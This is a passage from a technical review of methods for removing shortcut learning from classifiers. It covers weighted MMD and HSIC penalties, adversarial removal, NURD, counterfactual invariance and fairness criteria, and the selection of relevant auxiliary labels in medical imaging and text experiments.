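Under shift, the full method's lead over weights alone is about three times the standard error of the difference, if the runs are independent. Its lead over ordinary training is larger but only about two standard errors, because the ordinary networks' results varied widely. With only five runs, the standard errors are also imprecise.

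The ideal predictor would have the same AUROC in both columns. Under shift, AUROC falls by 0.10 with the full method and by 0.17 with weights alone, so the penalty reduced the networks' reliance on sex but did not eliminate it.

Ordinary training reached only 0.71 without shift, which is surprisingly low because using sex as a shortcut should help on such data. These networks made only 10 passes through the training data, which may have been too few, although the weighted networks reached 0.86 in the same number. In the later experiment by Makar and D'Amour, ordinary training was best without shift, but the networks made 50 passes and the sampling scheme was slightly different. The error estimates in that experiment come from resampling the test images, so they don't include variation between training runs.

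Makar and D'Amour also examined why the full method did better than a penalty calculated separately within each label. Both should remove the shortcut in theory, but the separate calculation relies on very small groups. In their data, a batch of 64 X-rays contains on average about 19 patients with pneumonia, only two of whom are men. In the separate calculation, those two provide all the information about men with pneumonia. In the weighted penalty, they carry only about 30% of the weight for men. With the weighted penalty, the MMD measured in training was also a better guide to the MMD on test data.

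In both experiments, the researchers created the association by combining images or leaving out healthy women. They knew V for every example, and every group was present in training. These conditions suit the method, so the results don't show how well it works when an association arises naturally and other features of the data change along with it.

### Training an adversary to detect V

Adversarial removal has the same aim but uses a second network, the adversary, instead of the MMD. The adversary learns to predict V from the representation, while the main network learns to predict the label and make the adversary fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, write the two objectives as follows:

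adversary: minimise the loss on V

main network: minimise the loss on the label − the adversary's loss on V

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a gradient reversal layer, which lets both networks be trained together. The layer passes the representation to the adversary unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient that comes back. Each update therefore improves the adversary while changing the representation to make V harder to predict.

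Information about V can remain in a representation even when the adversary fails to predict V. Elazar and Goldberg trained networks to predict the sentiment of tweets, with the author's race, estimated partly from language, as V. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49%, where chance was 50%. But a new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished representations, predicted V with 56% accuracy on the same tweets and 59.7% on new ones. Without adversarial training, the accuracy on the original tweets was 64.5%, so the method had removed only some of the information. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries removed more of it, but not all.

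Elazar and Goldberg used balanced data, where V and the label were unrelated. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, identified a further problem that arises when the two are associated. If 90% of birds match their background, the adversary can predict the background with 90% accuracy from a representation that contains only information about the bird. Making the adversary fail could then require removing some of that information.

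Kumar and colleagues proved, for a linear layer on top of a fixed representation, that a layer whose output still contains the shortcut feature can give the adversary the same accuracy as one whose output does not, while giving the main task a larger margin. Training may therefore keep the feature. In their experiments on MultiNLI, adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate the use of negation words as a shortcut. On two sets of tweets, it did not significantly reduce shortcut use. In one test, it made a classifier that had not used the shortcut start to use it.

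Balancing the groups should remove this second problem, but it was not enough in one comparison. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays, with sex as V and a 95% association. The table shows their results when the association was flipped, and how accurately a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the representation.

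| | AUROC, association flipped | Accuracy in identifying sex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversarial removal | 0.64 | 69% |
| Oversampling the rare groups | 0.84 | 67% |
| Both | 0.72 | 61% |

Combining the two methods left the least information about sex but gave a lower AUROC than oversampling alone, so removing more information about V doesn't guarantee better predictions.

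The MMD penalty avoids the contest between two networks because a formula gives the best function f directly. But as with adversarial removal, another classifier might still recover V even when the MMD is small, because the MMD is estimated from a few examples with one kernel and bandwidth.

### Nuisance-randomised distillation

Puli and colleagues developed a closely related method, nuisance-randomised distillation (NURD), in 2021. Like the MMD method, NURD makes the data resemble P°, which they call the "nuisance-randomized distribution", and penalises the representation, but it does both differently.

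For the first step, NURD weights each example by P(y) / P(y | v), which equals u when V has a few values. NURD estimates P(y | v) with a separate model, so V can also be as complex as part of an image. The MMD method was designed for a V with two values. Makar and colleagues suggest extending it by adding an MMD term for every pair of values, so five types of background would require ten terms.

NURD penalises dependence between V and the pair made up of the label and the representation. This is stricter than requiring the representation alone to be independent of V. For example, the classifier that was right on 90% of water photographs and 60% of land photographs had an MMD of zero under P°. NURD would penalise it, because comparing its answers with the true labels gives information about the background. The penalty also discourages features that mix the label with V, which a network could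 still exploit under P°.

NURD measures dependence by mutual information, which is zero only when two variables are independent. It estimates mutual information with a second network, called a critic, which the developer has to keep updating as the representation changes. Adversarial removal also needs a second network, but the gradient reversal layer lets both networks train together, whereas NURD alternates between updating the critic and the classifier.

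Puli and colleagues tested NURD with the border of each image as V, so nobody had to label the backgrounds. They trained on bird photographs with a 90% association between bird type and background, and tested with the association flipped. NURD's accuracy was 83%, compared with 66% for ordinary training and 90% for a network trained on data without the association. For pneumonia, they combined X-rays from two collections so that 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one and 90% of the healthy cases from the other. On test data with these proportions reversed, NURD reached 61% and ordinary training 37%, where guessing would give 50%. On data like the training data, NURD reached 75% and ordinary training 89%.

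They also tried replacing the weights with a generative model that produced new images for each combination of label and V. On X-rays this version reached only 41% with the association flipped. On the bird photographs, classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real ones, possibly because the generative model had only 3,510 photographs to learn from.

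## Why the right penalty depends on what causes what

The weighted MMD penalty compares representations across the two backgrounds under P°. A developer could also leave out the weights or compare the backgrounds separately for each kind of bird. These penalties enforce different statistical conditions, and a condition that removes a shortcut from one dataset can damage a classifier trained on another. Veitch and colleagues showed that the right condition depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label, and on why V and the label are associated. They started from a requirement on individual predictions.

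### Counterfactual invariance

Developers sometimes test a classifier by editing something that shouldn't matter. With a program that judges the sentiment of restaurant reviews, they might change "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and check that the output stays the same. Veitch and colleagues define what it means to pass such a stress test in general. Let X(v) be the input as it would have been if V had been v and nothing else had changed. A predictor f has counterfactual invariance if

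f(X(v)) = f(X(v′)) for all values v and v′

apart from cases with probability zero. In the bird example, the classifier must give the same answer for a photograph of a duck on a lake and for the photograph that the same duck would have produced on a lawn.

Nobody can check this directly, because the data contain only one of the two photographs. However, an invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that V does not influence, such as the bird's appearance. A causal graph shows how that part relates to V and the label in ordinary data, and this relationship gives developers a condition they can measure.

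### The condition for each graph

Suppose a program predicts a film review's star rating from its text, with the film's genre as V. This is anti-causal prediction, because the reviewer's opinion causes the text. The program's output changes when "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, becomes "Hugh Grant", a romance actor. Genre might predict the rating because fans of romantic comedies rate all films more highly than horror fans do. Words that express the reviewer's opinion are then associated with genre, but only through the rating. Among reviews with the same rating, they are independent of it. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies

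f(X) ⊥ V | Y

which means that the prediction is independent of V within each label.

Now suppose the program predicts whether readers will vote a product review "helpful", with the review's sentiment as V. This is causal-direction prediction, because readers vote after reading the text. If the association has a common cause, such as the type of product, then the part of the text that sentiment doesn't influence is independent of sentiment. An invariant predictor satisfies plain independence:

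f(X) ⊥ V

It generally fails the within-label condition, because the votes depend on both the text and the type of product. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed and half are about books rather than clothes, with no link between the two. A brief clothing review has a 10% chance of being helpful, and being detailed or being about a book each adds 40 percentage points. Suppose also that 90% of book reviews and 10% of clothing reviews are positive. Then half of both the positive and negative reviews are detailed, but among helpful reviews, 65% of the positive ones and 79% of the negative ones are. A helpful negative review is probably about clothes, so detail is more likely to be the reason for its votes. A penalty that compares positive and negative reviews within each label would therefore discourage the program from using detail, even though it is legitimate content.

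Selection changes the condition again. Suppose there is no common cause, but a website hides most negative reviews that readers did not find helpful. The remaining negative reviews are helpful more often than the positive ones, so they are also detailed more often. Detail and sentiment are therefore associated in the data as a whole, but not among reviews with the same label. The table gives the full result.

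| What causes what | Why V and the label are associated | What an invariant predictor satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Common cause or selection | Independence within each label |
| The input causes the label | Common cause only | Plain independence |
| The input causes the label | Selection only, and the association is purely spurious | Independence within each label |

The theorem gives no condition for causal-direction data that have both a common cause and selection. For the other cases, Veitch and colleagues turn the condition into an MMD penalty. The plain penalty (called the marginal penalty in the literature) compares all examples with V=0 to all examples with V=1. The within-label penalty (called the conditional penalty) makes this comparison separately for each label and adds the results.

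### How the wrong condition destroys signal

The bird photographs are anti-causal data, so the plain penalty is wrong for them unless the developer also uses weights. Suppose the ideal predictor's average output is 0.8 for waterbirds and 0.2 for landbirds, on either background. In the invented collection, 90% of the birds on water and 10% of the birds on land are waterbirds. The average output is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 on water and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 on land. The gap between these averages increases the plain penalty, even though the predictor ignores the background.

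If a predictor uses only the bird, the gap is 0.8 times the difference between its average outputs for waterbirds and landbirds, so it can close the gap only by giving both the same average output. A predictor that still distinguishes the birds has to use the background in reverse to close the gap, as in the lower half of the table.

| Average output | Waterbirds | Landbirds | All birds on that background |
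|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor, water | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Ideal predictor, land | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Reversed shortcut, water | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Reversed shortcut, land | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The second predictor has equal averages only because it scores every kind of bird 0.40 lower on water than on land. The penalty has replaced the original shortcut with one that uses the background in the opposite direction.

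Makar and D'Amour proved that the ideal predictor violates plain independence under every distribution in the family except P°, as long as its average output differs between the two labels. Makar and colleagues showed that, for linear classifiers, the ideal predictor has an unweighted MMD above zero on biased data, so a penalty that pushes the MMD below that level rules out the ideal predictor. This helps explain why their unweighted version gave stable but poor results on the bird photographs.

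Weighting to P° removes the conflict between the penalty and the ideal predictor. Half of the birds on each background are then waterbirds, so the predictor averages 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 on both.

### Small batches

The within-label penalty avoids the conflict without weights, because it compares waterbirds only with waterbirds and landbirds only with landbirds. But dividing a small batch by label leaves very few examples to compare, as in the chest X-ray experiment.

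On Makar and colleagues' bird photographs, the within-label penalty gave much lower accuracy than the weighted penalty at a batch size of 16, and its AUROC varied more at every batch size they tried. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024, so even the rarest combinations of label and V in their review data would have had about 150 examples per batch. This may be why the within-label penalty worked better for them.

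Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, move part of the calculation out of the batch. Their measure, CIRCE, subtracts from V its expected value given the example's label. If water counts as 1 and land as 0, the expected value for waterbirds in the invented collection is 0.9, so the remainder is 0.1 for a waterbird on water and −0.9 for one on land. Training then penalises any association between the representation and these remainders, using kernels to capture more than simple correlations. The expected values depend only on V and the label, so the developer can estimate them once, before training, from a separate set of examples. With suitable kernels, CIRCE is zero exactly when the representation is independent of V within each label. It also works when the label or V is continuous and dividing the batch by label is impossible.

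### Tests on text

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties by training BERT on Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. In the first experiment, the label was whether a review gave at least four stars, and V was a coin flip. They wrote V into the text by adding one meaningless suffix to common words such as "the" when V was 1 and another when V was 0. They then selected reviews so that V and the label matched 30% of the time. Because they had created V, they could swap the suffixes and see exactly how the prediction for each review changed.

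These data are anti-causal because reviewers write the text to explain their rating. The within-label penalty reduced changes in the predicted label to 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% at best for the plain penalty. A strong plain penalty could also stabilize the predicted probabilities, but accuracy then became very low, as expected if the penalty removes information about the rating.

In the second experiment, V was the star rating, a rough measure of sentiment. One task was to predict helpful votes, which is causal-direction prediction. The other was the "Clothing" tag task mentioned earlier, which is anti-causal because the type of product affects what reviewers write. Veitch and colleagues replaced positive adjectives with negative ones, and vice versa, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

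On each task, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. On the tag task, the plain penalty made them more sensitive than they were without a penalty. A reversed shortcut would produce this result, but the experiment did not test for one directly. The matching penalty also gave the best accuracy when the association between sentiment and the label changed. On the votes task, BERT without a penalty did worse than chance when the association was strongly reversed.

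The votes task is only partly natural, because Veitch and colleagues created the association by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to count as helpful. The adjective swap is also a crude edit, since sentiment affects more than adjectives.

MultiNLI provides a test with an association that the researchers did not create. Its annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. V is again the presence of a negation word. The within-label penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy with little loss of average accuracy, while the plain penalty brought no improvement. But when the within-label penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every sentence pair the same label, and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

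### Choosing the condition from data

A developer who doesn't know the causal structure could try to infer the right condition. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) does this with data from several environments, such as different hospitals, using a label for the environment in place of V. The method measures how far a representation violates three conditions: plain independence from the environment, independence from the environment within each label, and independence of the label from the environment given the representation. Training mainly penalises the smallest violation. The idea is that a useful representation can satisfy only the right condition.

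With 5,000 synthetic examples, the method identified the right structure in at least 95% of runs. On five datasets simulated from published causal networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, statistical tests rejected all three conditions, so the method could only choose the closest one.

Their experiment with coloured digits shows that choosing the right condition, in this case independence within each label, isn't enough. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. Colour matched the label for 90% of the digits in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test data.

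| Method | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2% |
| Fixed penalty for a wrong condition | 21.3% |
| Fixed penalty for the right condition (CIRCE) | 10.3% |
| Condition chosen from the data | 45.2% |

CIRCE did worst, with about the accuracy of a classifier that used only colour. Behnam and Wang attribute this to its penalty not overcoming the shortcut within the training budget that all the methods shared. The wrong condition did worse than ordinary training, but by less than the variation between runs. Even the best method scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and Behnam and Wang had chosen its penalty strength using accuracy on the test data.

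### The link to fairness criteria

Fairness researchers use the same conditions when V is a protected attribute such as sex or race. They call independence within each label "separation" and usually measure it by equalised odds. For a pneumonia detector, equalised odds requires the average prediction to be the same for men and women with pneumonia, and the same for healthy men and women. They usually measure plain independence by demographic parity, which requires the average prediction for all men to equal that for all women.

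Makar and D'Amour proved two propositions that connect separation to shortcuts in anti-causal data. The first is that any predictor that satisfies separation is risk-invariant. The loss on an example depends only on the prediction and the label, so if predictions for a given label have the same distribution for both sexes, the average losses R(0, y) and R(1, y) are equal, which is all risk invariance requires. The second is that the ideal predictor satisfies separation, because X\* is independent of V given the label.

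These results bear on the debate over whether fairness reduces accuracy. Enforcing separation generally reduces accuracy on data like the training data, where the shortcut helps. But it doesn't hurt a developer who wants the best performance that stays the same as the association changes, because the best risk-invariant predictor already satisfies separation. Demographic parity conflicts with that goal whenever pneumonia is more common in one sex.

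Makar and D'Amour tested this on the chest X-ray networks described earlier. They measured robustness as the gap between a network's highest and lowest logistic loss on the six test sets. Ordinary training did worst on robustness and on both fairness criteria. Networks closer to equalised odds were also more robust, and the weighted penalty did better than the within-label penalty on both measures. Networks closer to demographic parity were not consistently more robust. The unweighted penalty came closer to demographic parity than the weighted penalty did, but it was less robust because its network used sex in reverse, like the second predictor in the bird table. The ranking matches the theory, though the comparison covers only four methods on one dataset.

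Other causal structures lead to other fairness criteria. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) study counterfactual fairness, which is counterfactual invariance with a protected attribute as V. They consider three ways that data can become biased:

- **Measurement error.** Police bias affects which crimes enter the records, but not who commits them. Counterfactual fairness then corresponds to demographic parity.
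- **Selection on the label.** Both disease and social status affect who has laboratory tests, and the data include only people who had them. The matching criterion is equalised odds.
- **Selection on the input.** A bank has data only on its own customers, and both their finances and the protected attribute affect who becomes one. The matching criterion is calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of positive labels whatever their protected attribute.

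They simulated each bias in an income dataset and built a counterfactually fair predictor for each bias. The table shows how far each predictor was from satisfying each criterion.

| Bias | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Selection on the label | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Selection on the input | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

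Each predictor met its matching criterion almost exactly and did not meet the other two. The experiment shows that a fair predictor meets the criterion, but it does not show that meeting the criterion guarantees fairness.

### From independence back to invariance

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, because the conditions constrain only the distribution of predictions, while invariance applies to each prediction. Suppose a classifier misclassifies the darkest fifth of birds on water and the palest fifth on land. If a bird's shade is unrelated to its kind and its background, the classifier gets 80% of each kind right on each background, so its predictions are independent of the background within each label. But putting every bird on the other background would change the prediction for 40% of the photographs.

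Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that the gap can be as large as possible. In their simplest example, V and the prediction each have two values, and half of the predictions are positive for each value of V, so the prediction is independent of V. The same data could arise whether changing V would alter none of the predictions, all of them, or any fraction in between. Fawkes and Evans conclude that no set of independence conditions limits how often predictions would change.

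They also proved that, in almost all causal models where every variable is discrete, the only exactly invariant predictors are those that use only variables V does not influence. If V influences every variable, an invariant predictor has to give everyone the same output. The graph of Makar and colleagues is an exception because they assume that X\* can be recovered from the photograph.

Anthis and Veitch, by contrast, prove that the fairness criteria and counterfactual fairness are equivalent in their three cases. The two results differ because Anthis and Veitch assume faithfulness, meaning that no two causal effects cancel exactly. In the example of Fawkes and Evans, effects do cancel, since changing V turns as many predictions from positive to negative as from negative to positive. Exact cancellation would be unlikely in nature, but it is less so in a trained network, because a penalty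 on dependence favours any way of making the distributions equal, including cancellation.

Makar and D'Amour's approach avoids most of this difficulty because it aims for risk invariance, which needs only the weaker condition. The classifier that makes different mistakes on each background is 80% accurate no matter how strongly birds and backgrounds are associated. This may be enough for a hospital that wants a detector to keep working when the mix of patients changes, but not if the concern is whether a particular patient would have received a different diagnosis had V been different. The tests on text are more encouraging about individual predictions, which the matching penalty made more stable, but those tests covered only a few kinds of edit.

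Risk invariance also avoids the question of what a counterfactual means for an attribute such as race. Anthis and Veitch describe a Black defendant whose risk of reoffending a court is assessing. If he were White, his parents might have been White too, or the difference might go back further, and his schooling and neighbourhood might or might not have been the same. Different assumptions give different inputs X(v), and so different conclusions about whether a predictor is invariant.

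Counterfactual invariance can be undesirable when the association isn't purely spurious. Suppose a disease leaves a visible mark on X-rays, but only in men. The mark always indicates the disease, however common the disease is in each sex. An invariant predictor must ignore the mark, because it would disappear if the patient were a woman. Veitch and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that the best invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case loss.

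## Finding the shortcuts among many auxiliary labels

The methods described so far assume that the developer knows which auxiliary label marks the shortcut. Medical images often come with a dozen or more recorded attributes, such as the patient's age, sex and other illnesses, the clinic and the type of camera. Only some of them affect how the image looks. A developer could correct for every recorded attribute, but this has a drawback.

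Suppose the invented collection of 1,000 birds also records ten other facts about each bird, none visible in the photograph. Each fact has two values, matches the kind of bird 60% of the time, and is otherwise unrelated to the other labels. Weighting for the background alone gives an effective sample size of 360. Weighting for all eleven labels reduces it to about 98, even if the developer knows the exact weights. Counting the birds in each group would not give usable estimates of those weights, because the eleven labels and the kind of bird form 4,096 groups, and at least three quarters of them would be empty.

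Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, therefore first select the labels that matter and then correct only for those.

### Two tests for each label

Their running example is a classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It works from photographs of the back of the eye, taken with an instrument called a funduscope.

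Their causal graph extends the one used by Makar and colleagues. The disease still affects the image only through the content X\*. Some auxiliary labels, called relevant, also affect the image directly. Examples are the quality of the funduscope and the patient's sex, which affects the shape of the retina. The remaining labels, called redundant, don't affect the image directly but can be linked to the disease or to the relevant labels in any way. As before, the disease and the relevant labels don't cause each other. Another assumption is that the image doesn't cause any auxiliary label.

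Under this graph, the best predictor uses only X\* once the disease is made independent of the relevant labels. Likewise, overlap has to hold only for those labels, which in the bird example means 4 groups instead of 4,096.

A label V is relevant only if it passes two tests:

1. V is associated with the disease among patients who are alike on all the other auxiliary labels.
2. V is associated with the image among patients who are alike on the disease and on all the other auxiliary labels.

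The table applies the tests to Zheng and Makar's examples, assuming that funduscope quality and sex are both associated with the disease in the data.

| Auxiliary label | Linked to the disease, given the other labels | Linked to the image, given the disease and the other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Funduscope quality | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes |
| High sugar intake | Yes | No |
| Kidney disease | Yes | No |
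| Wealth | Possibly | No |
| Cervical cancer | No | No |

Holding the other labels fixed removes a label's indirect associations with the retinal image. Cervical cancer is associated with the image because all the patients who have it are women, so the association disappears when only women are compared. Sugar intake is associated with the image because it can lead to the disease, so that association disappears among patients with the same grade of disease.

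Holding a label fixed can also create a link, which is why the entry for wealth is uncertain. Suppose good funduscopes are found in wealthy areas and in specialist clinics that treat severe cases. A poorer patient photographed with a good funduscope is then probably at a specialist clinic, and so more likely to have the disease. The first test would keep wealth, but the second would discard it.

In theory the second test is enough by itself. The first is still useful because it doesn't involve images and leaves fewer labels for the second, which is harder to run.

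Both tests can fail when two labels record nearly the same thing, such as the clinic and the model of its only camera. Each label adds almost no information once the other is known, so the tests may discard both even though the camera affects every image. The theory's assumption that a direct causal link always shows up as an association excludes this case.

### Testing a summary of the image

The second test checks whether a label is associated with an image, which may consist of tens of thousands of numbers. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues showed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) that the usual tests become less likely to detect a difference or an association as the number of dimensions grows, even when the difference or association stays equally strong.

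These tests compare examples by the overall distance between them, and a small feature barely changes that distance. Suppose each number in an image varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the shortcut shifts one of them by 1. With ten numbers, the squared distance between two images averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 9, and the shift adds 1 to the average. For colour images of 128 × 128 pixels, which have 49,152 numbers each, the squared distance averages about 98,000, with a standard deviation of about 630, and the shift still adds only 1.

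Zheng and Makar replace the image with a short summary, which is the output of a network trained to predict the auxiliary labels from the image. They train this network on half of the training data, then run it on the other half and test whether its predictions are associated with each label. The split matters because a network can memorise the labels of its training examples, which would make even an attribute that isn't visible in the image look detectable.

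The summary can't create a false link, because if the image is independent of V, so is anything computed from the image alone. But it could miss a real link, so the proof requires that some network of the chosen type can predict every relevant label perfectly. For labels with two values, an error rate below the share of the smallest group is enough. In the bird collection, each rare group makes up 5% of the photographs, so a network would meet this condition by identifying the background with less than 5% error.

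Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024) developed the same idea into a general framework in *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*. A network turns the image into a list of features, and a standard test then uses those features. They show that the resulting test is valid for several kinds of network, including those trained without labels or on another task. They applied it to brain scans and personality traits in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and confirmed several earlier findings of no association.

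### False alarms and missed shortcuts

For both steps, Zheng and Makar use the kernel test from *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012). The test predicts each of the two variables from the ones held fixed, subtracts the predictions, and checks whether the remainders are associated.

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) explains why this test often reports links that don't exist. The predictions are never exact, and if both are wrong in similar places, the remainders share a pattern that looks like a real association. In two synthetic settings, the test raised false alarms in 21% and 10% of cases. In another experiment, fitting the predictions on 1,000 examples instead of 200 kept false alarms under control.

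The problem is easy when the variables held fixed have only a few combinations of values, because an ordinary test can compare examples within each combination. A long list of labels has too many combinations for this. *Approximate Kernel-based Conditional Independence Tests for Fast Non-Parametric Causal Discovery* (2017) found that the kernel test became badly calibrated as the number of variables held fixed rose to ten. Zheng and Makar's first test holds eleven fixed when there are twelve auxiliary labels.

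Conditional independence is fundamentally harder to test when the attribute held fixed is continuous, such as age. Shah and Peters, in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018), proved that no test can limit false alarms for every continuous distribution and still detect real links. In an example from He and colleagues, two variables both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. Holding the third variable fixed would remove the association, but no realistic test would detect this.

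A false alarm keeps a redundant label, which makes the weights more variable, while a missed link leaves a shortcut uncorrected. Because they run many tests, Zheng and Makar accept a link only if its p-value is below 0.001. This reduces false alarms but makes missed links more likely. They expect small selection errors to have only a mild effect on the final classifier, but leave the proof to later work.

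### Weights from shuffled labels

The selected labels may have many values or be continuous, so counting the examples in each group no longer works. Zheng and Makar instead use a method from *Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2019) designed for estimating the effects of treatments.

The developer copies the table of labels and shuffles the Y column of the copy. Shuffling leaves the share of each label unchanged but breaks its link with V, so the copy resembles a sample from P°. The developer then trains a classifier to tell whether a pair (y, v) comes from the real table or the shuffled one. The weight for each example is the classifier's odds that its pair is shuffled:

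u(y,v) = P(shuffled | y, v) / P(real | y, v)

In the bird collection, waterbirds on water make up 450 of the real pairs and about 250 of the shuffled ones. A perfect classifier therefore gives such a pair odds of 250/450, or 0.56, of being shuffled. Waterbirds on land make up 50 real pairs and about 250 shuffled ones, so their odds are 250/50, or 5. These odds equal the weights found earlier by counting.

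The classifier always learns to separate real pairs from shuffled ones, so the same method works whether V is a yes-or-no label, an age or a list of several attributes. The classifier fills gaps between observed values, for example by treating similar ages alike. It must output accurate probabilities, which a standard loss such as logistic loss encourages. Arbour and colleagues also average the weights over several shuffles, because a single shuffle can leave some association by chance. They proved limits on the bias and variance of the estimates. These limits depend on the classifier's error, so developers can choose the classifier's settings by ordinary cross-validation.

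### The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion

The MMD penalty was designed for a V with two values, so it also needs replacing. Zheng and Makar instead use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures the association between two variables of any type.

The HSIC uses one kernel k for the similarity of two representations and another, l, for the similarity of their auxiliary labels. For every pair of examples i and j, the developer calculates both similarities and centres them, which means subtracting the average for i and the average for j and adding back the overall average. Then

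HSIC = average over all pairs of (centred k × centred l)

HSIC is large when examples with similar labels also have similar representations. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, the true HSIC is zero only if the representation and the labels are independent.

When V has two values, the HSIC is MMD² multiplied by a constant. The constant is 1/8 if both values are equally common and l is 1 for matching labels and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example with two photographs on each background, an MMD² of 0.43 corresponds to an HSIC of about 0.05. HSIC is more useful for more complicated labels, because a single HSIC term replaces the separate MMD terms for each pair of values and can also cover several labels at once.

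Training minimises

weighted loss + α × weighted HSIC

where the weights make both terms refer to P°. To choose α and the bandwidth, Zheng and Makar calculate the HSIC on validation data, then shuffle the auxiliary labels 100 times and recalculate it each time. They reject any setting whose real HSIC is above almost all the shuffled values, and choose the remaining network with the highest AUROC.

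### Results on birds and retinas

The first experiment used a version of Waterbirds with twelve auxiliary labels. Two of them marked shortcuts. One shortcut was the background, which matched the bird about 75% of the time, and the other was a set of small black patches imitating camera faults, which matched it about 65% of the time. The remaining ten auxiliary labels influenced the main label but not the image.

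The tests identified both shortcuts in all 10 runs when they used the summary, but in only 1 run when they used raw pixels. In the other 9 raw-pixel runs, they found only one. The full method also had the best AUROC when the associations were flipped. Networks with the HSIC penalty did better than those with an L2 penalty, even when they used all twelve labels or an incomplete selection.

This is good evidence for using the summary, but weaker evidence that the tests can reject redundant labels. Each of the ten was present in only 1% of examples, so about 90% of the images had none of them. Common attributes, such as kidney disease in a clinic for diabetics, would give the tests more chances to produce false positives. They would also inflate the weights more, so the experiment may understate the benefit of selection.

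The second experiment used real retinal photographs with five grades of disease. Zheng and Makar added black patches to 90% of the images without disease and 10% of those with it. The patches were the only auxiliary label, so this experiment tested the weights and the penalty but not the selection step. The table shows the average AUROC over 10 runs.

| | Association flipped | Patches unrelated to disease | Same as training |
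|---|---|---|---|
| L2 penalty | 0.69 (0.009) | 0.82 (0.003) | 0.92 (0.001) |
| Weights and L2 penalty | 0.68 (0.015) | 0.82 (0.005) | 0.92 (0.001) |
| Weights and HSIC penalty | 0.72 (0.026) | 0.83 (0.007) | 0.91 (0.007) |

Zheng and Makar's method leads the others by only 0.03 to 0.04 under the most severe shift, though they write that it "vastly outperforms" them. The paper's column heading labels the figures in brackets as standard errors, but the caption labels them as standard deviations. If they are standard errors, the lead is 1.1 to 1.3 times the standard error of the difference and could easily be chance. If they are standard deviations, the lead is more than three standard errors and probably real, but still small. Either way, their network kept most of its reliance on the patches. Its AUROC fell by 0.19 between the training association and the flipped one, compared with 0.23 for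 the network with only an L2 penalty.

### Ranking attributes before training

A developer can also use the two links to decide which attributes to investigate. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, a method that scores each attribute on its utility (how much it reveals about the label) and its detectability (how well a network can predict it from the input). *Data AUDIT* (2023) had applied the same criteria to medical images, and G-AUDIT extends them to text and tables of patient data.

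They measure detectability separately within each label for anti-causal data, much as Zheng and Makar's second test does, but not for causal-direction data, where holding the label fixed could create a false link between the input and the attribute.

They applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, where the task was to separate malignant from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
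|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three highest-ranked attributes describe how the images were collected rather than the patients. Networks could predict the original height and width even though Drenkow and colleagues had resized every image to the same dimensions. These attributes probably reflect which camera or clinic produced the image. To estimate the possible harm, the researchers added a fully visible artificial mark that was as informative about the label as these attributes. Reversing the mark's association with the label lowered the AUROC by about 0.2.

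G-AUDIT scores each attribute without holding the others fixed, so its scores don't show whether year, height and width reflect three shortcuts or one. However, it won't discard all three just because they overlap. Someone with medical knowledge still has to judge whether a high-ranking attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate sign of disease. Neither G-AUDIT nor Zheng and Makar's tests can find a shortcut that no recorded attribute reflects.

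## Removing a shortcut that nobody has labelled

Often nobody has labelled the shortcut because nobody knew about it. Researchers have tried to use weaker information instead, such as where each example came from or which examples a trained network gets wrong.

### Labels for where the data came from

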